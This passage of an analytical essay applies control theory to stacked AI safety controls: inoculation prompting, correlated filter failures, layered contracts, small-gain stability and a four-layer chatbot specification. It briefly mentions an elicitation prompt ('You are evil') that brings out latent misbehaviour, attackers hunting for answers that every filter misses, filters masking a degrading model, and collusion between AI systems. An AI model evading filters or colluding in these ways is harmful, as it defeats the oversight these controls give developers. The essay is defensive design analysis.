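Developers can also use interference on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, they ask a model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows less of the trait later, without the request. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time* (2025) gives a simple model of why this works. Suppose training rewards a trait up to a level of 0.9, and the model starts at 0.1 without the request and 0.7 with it. Ordinary training raises the trait by 0.8. Training with the request raises it by only 0.2, and if half of that carries over to ordinary use, the trait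 ends at 0.2 instead of 0.9 (own calculation with invented numbers).

The trait remains, though. The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training* (2025), found that a model inoculated in this way seldom misbehaved by default but did so readily when told "You are evil". Telling it that it writes insecure code also brought out some of the misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit the trait in the first place, perhaps because the model refuses them, and the method is less effective when they fail. Combining prompts with training in this way makes the result of training depend on which prompts people use later.

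### Two filters with the same blind spot

Even controls that don't disturb each other may add little protection. If two filters each miss 10% of bad answers and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same answers, they still miss 10%. In between, with a correlation of r between their failures, they miss

1% + r · 9%.

A correlation of 0.2 is enough to raise the combined rate to 2.8% (own calculation).

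Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate why correlated failures matter with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They compare seven alignment techniques, including RLHF and AI debate, against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities. They tentatively conclude that many techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their comparison is theoretical, and they don't estimate the correlations.

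They also argue that a less reliable technique may be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a developer already has a filter that misses 10% of the answers it should catch. Adding a second filter that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, lowers the combined miss rate to 5%. Adding one that misses 20%, independently of the first, lowers it to 2% (own calculations).

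Control theory has no special method for making failures independent, but it does help identify when to expect correlated ones. Listing each control's sensor shows when two controls depend on the same sensor or the same human labels. Two filters that fail independently on ordinary text may not do so under attack, because an attacker searches for answers that both miss.

### Faster inner loops and stated assumptions

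Engineers have long combined control loops, and they often keep the loops from interfering by making the inner one much faster than the outer one. Suppose an inner controller closes half the remaining gap to its setting at each step, and an outer controller changes that setting by 1.5 times the error it measures. If the outer controller acts at every step, it keeps adjusting before the inner one has finished, and errors grow by about 12% a step. If it acts every tenth step, the inner controller closes 99.9% of the gap between adjustments, and each adjustment halves the error and reverses its sign (own calculations).

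The controls on a language model differ greatly in speed. Steering acts on every token, a filter may check every answer, and a training run takes days or weeks. Even with this separation, a fast filter can hide faults by keeping the released answers steady while the model behind it gets worse, so training needs a measurement of how much the filter is correcting.

Another remedy is to specify what each layer needs and what it provides. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. An *assume–guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees, and a component satisfies the contract if it delivers G in every environment where A holds. When two contracts combine, the guarantees of one can satisfy the assumptions of the other.

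Their example is a wheeled robot that must keep returning to base, gather something and recharge between visits, and never enter a danger zone. The top layer decides which regions to visit and in what order, the middle layer plans a path made of points joined by straight lines, and the bottom layer runs the motors. If the bottom layer can guarantee that the robot stays within 20 centimetres (an invented figure) of those lines, the middle layer only has to keep the lines further than that from the danger zone, and can ignore the motors.

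The guarantees Perrier wants between his layers could take this form. He adds that a guarantee about a model's output must allow for both the random choice of tokens and uncertainty about the weights.

A contract for steering might guarantee that a feature's strength stays within 0.5 of its target, assuming that the prompts resemble those in the developers' test set and that the weights haven't changed since the developers computed the gains. The second assumption is easy to check, because the developers know that every training run breaks it and that they must then recompute the gains and repeat the tests before release. The first is much harder to check, because users choose the prompts and an attacker will deliberately choose ones unlike the test set. Nobody can measure how far a strange prompt is from a familiar one as well as the robot's designers could measure 20 centimetres.

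### The small-gain condition

The *small-gain condition* covers layers that affect each other in a circle. The *gain* of a component here is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If two stable components feed into each other, with gains γ₁ and γ₂, the loop is sure to be stable when

γ₁ · γ₂ < 1.

In a hypothetical company, one team responds to complaints about refusals by steering the model to be more agreeable, and another responds to successful jailbreaks by training it to refuse more. For each percentage point that refusals rise, the first team's steering raises the jailbreak rate by up to 0.6 points. For each point that jailbreaks rise, the second team's training raises refusals by up to 1.2 points. Multiplying these gives 0.72, so a one-point rise in refusals leads to a further rise of at most 0.72 points, then at most 0.52, and the effect dies away. If the second team's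 training raised refusals by 1.8 points instead, the product would be 1.08, and each team's corrections could make the other's problem worse indefinitely (own calculations with invented numbers).

Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, sets out how to extend the check to larger linear systems. Gains multiply when components form a chain and add when they work side by side. A loop that passes the test has a gain of at most

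1 / (1/γ₁ − γ₂),

which for the two teams is 2.14. An engineer can then treat the whole loop as one component and test it against the next. If a third process feeds back with a gain of at most 0.4, the new product is 0.86 and the larger loop is stable too (own calculations). The engineer works up the hierarchy in this way and needs only bounds on the gains, not the equations inside each component.

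That makes the condition attractive for systems that nobody understands well. But a design that fails it isn't necessarily unstable. In the cruise control example from the first section, the two responses of 10 multiply to 100, far above the limit, yet the system is stable if the car picks up speed gradually.

The bigger difficulty is finding the gains. Li and Kasneci measured one side of a possible loop, from steering to jailbreaks, but developers would also need to know how later training responds. A gain must also cover the largest possible response, not the average one. Bhargava and colleagues found that very short prompts can change a model's output drastically, so any valid bound for the prompt layer would be very large. The condition looks more useful for loops between training, evaluation and company policy, where changes are gradual and people keep records, than for loops that include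 a user's text.

### A game between two AI systems

Perrier also considers controls on two separate AI systems that affect each other, such as two agents trading in the same market. Each system has a state and chooses actions, and its state changes in a way that depends on both:

change in x_A = f_A(x_A, u_A, x_B, u_B) + noise,

with a matching equation for system B. Each has its own cost, which also depends on what the other does. The mathematics looks for a Nash equilibrium, using a pair of linked equations. They resemble the equation for P in the one-variable problem, except that each system's best action depends on the other's.

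He leaves the equations unsolved, but a one-step example shows what they are for. Two agents look after a shared database with an error of size x. Each makes a correction, u_A or u_B, and pays the squared remaining error plus the square of its own correction:

(x + u_A + u_B)² + u_A² for agent A.

At the equilibrium, each agent corrects a third of the error and has a loss of 0.222x². If each corrected 40%, each agent's loss would fall to 0.2x². Neither agent does this on its own, because it bears the full burden of its effort but gets only half the benefit (own calculations).

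Perrier proposes fixing a bad equilibrium by changing the game, as he does for a deceptive model. In the database example, doubling the weight each agent's objective gives to the remaining error is enough to make the 40% corrections an equilibrium (own calculation). He also suggests using the equations to detect harmful collusion and to find strategies for one system that stay safe however the other behaves.

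The example is easy because there is one shared number and both objectives are known. In Perrier's general version, each system's strategy may depend on the full state of the other, which rival companies would probably not reveal. He concedes that the equations may be too hard to solve. A standard numerical method divides each variable into steps. With 20 variables and ten steps for each, it would need 10²⁰ points (own calculation). For all but small AI systems, this part of the proposal is more useful for suggesting what a designer could change than for computing what the systems will do.

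### A specification for four layers

Even without a joint optimum, a developer can write a joint specification. The one below is for a chatbot that should seldom give harmful answers to ordinary users. (The design and its numbers are our own illustration. The controls are ones that earlier sections described or that Perrier lists.)

| | Prompt | Activations | Output filter | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
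| Control input | the developer's written instructions | strength of a push along one direction | release, redraw or refuse an answer, or refer it to a person | weight updates, training data, reward |
| Sensor | share of test conversations that follow the instructions | feature strength in the hidden vector | a classifier that plays no part in training | human ratings of unsteered, unfiltered answers |
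| Target | at least 99% from every kind of opening | at most 1% of answers harmful before filtering | at most 10% of the harmful answers that reach it get through | at most 2% of answers harmful without steering or filtering |
| Time scale | one conversation | one token | one answer | days to weeks |
| Assumptions | users' text does not override the instructions | weights unchanged since the developer computed the direction and gains | classifier's errors stay within measured limits | tests resemble real use and cover every behaviour that matters |
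| Sign of failure | instructions work from some openings and fail from others | pushes grow, or jailbreaks succeed more often | blocked answers increase, or people find harm that the filter missed | unfiltered fault rate rises while the released rate stays flat |

The controls' time scales and assumptions determine the order of work. After each training run, the developers recompute the steering direction, check it for side effects on refusals, and then measure the filter's error rate on steered answers. Training uses ratings of the answers as they were before steering and filtering, so these faster controls can't hide faults in the training.

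If every layer meets its target, at most 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, of answers reach users in a harmful form. Multiplying these rates is valid only because the filter's target applies to the answers that actually reach it. A developer could not use a 10% miss rate measured on harmful answers from an older, untreated model, because training and steering may remove mostly the obvious cases. The filter might then miss half of the rest, which would raise the released rate to 0.5%. To test the combined figure directly, people could rate a random sample of released answers. About 3,000 answers without a harmful one would give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% (own calculations).
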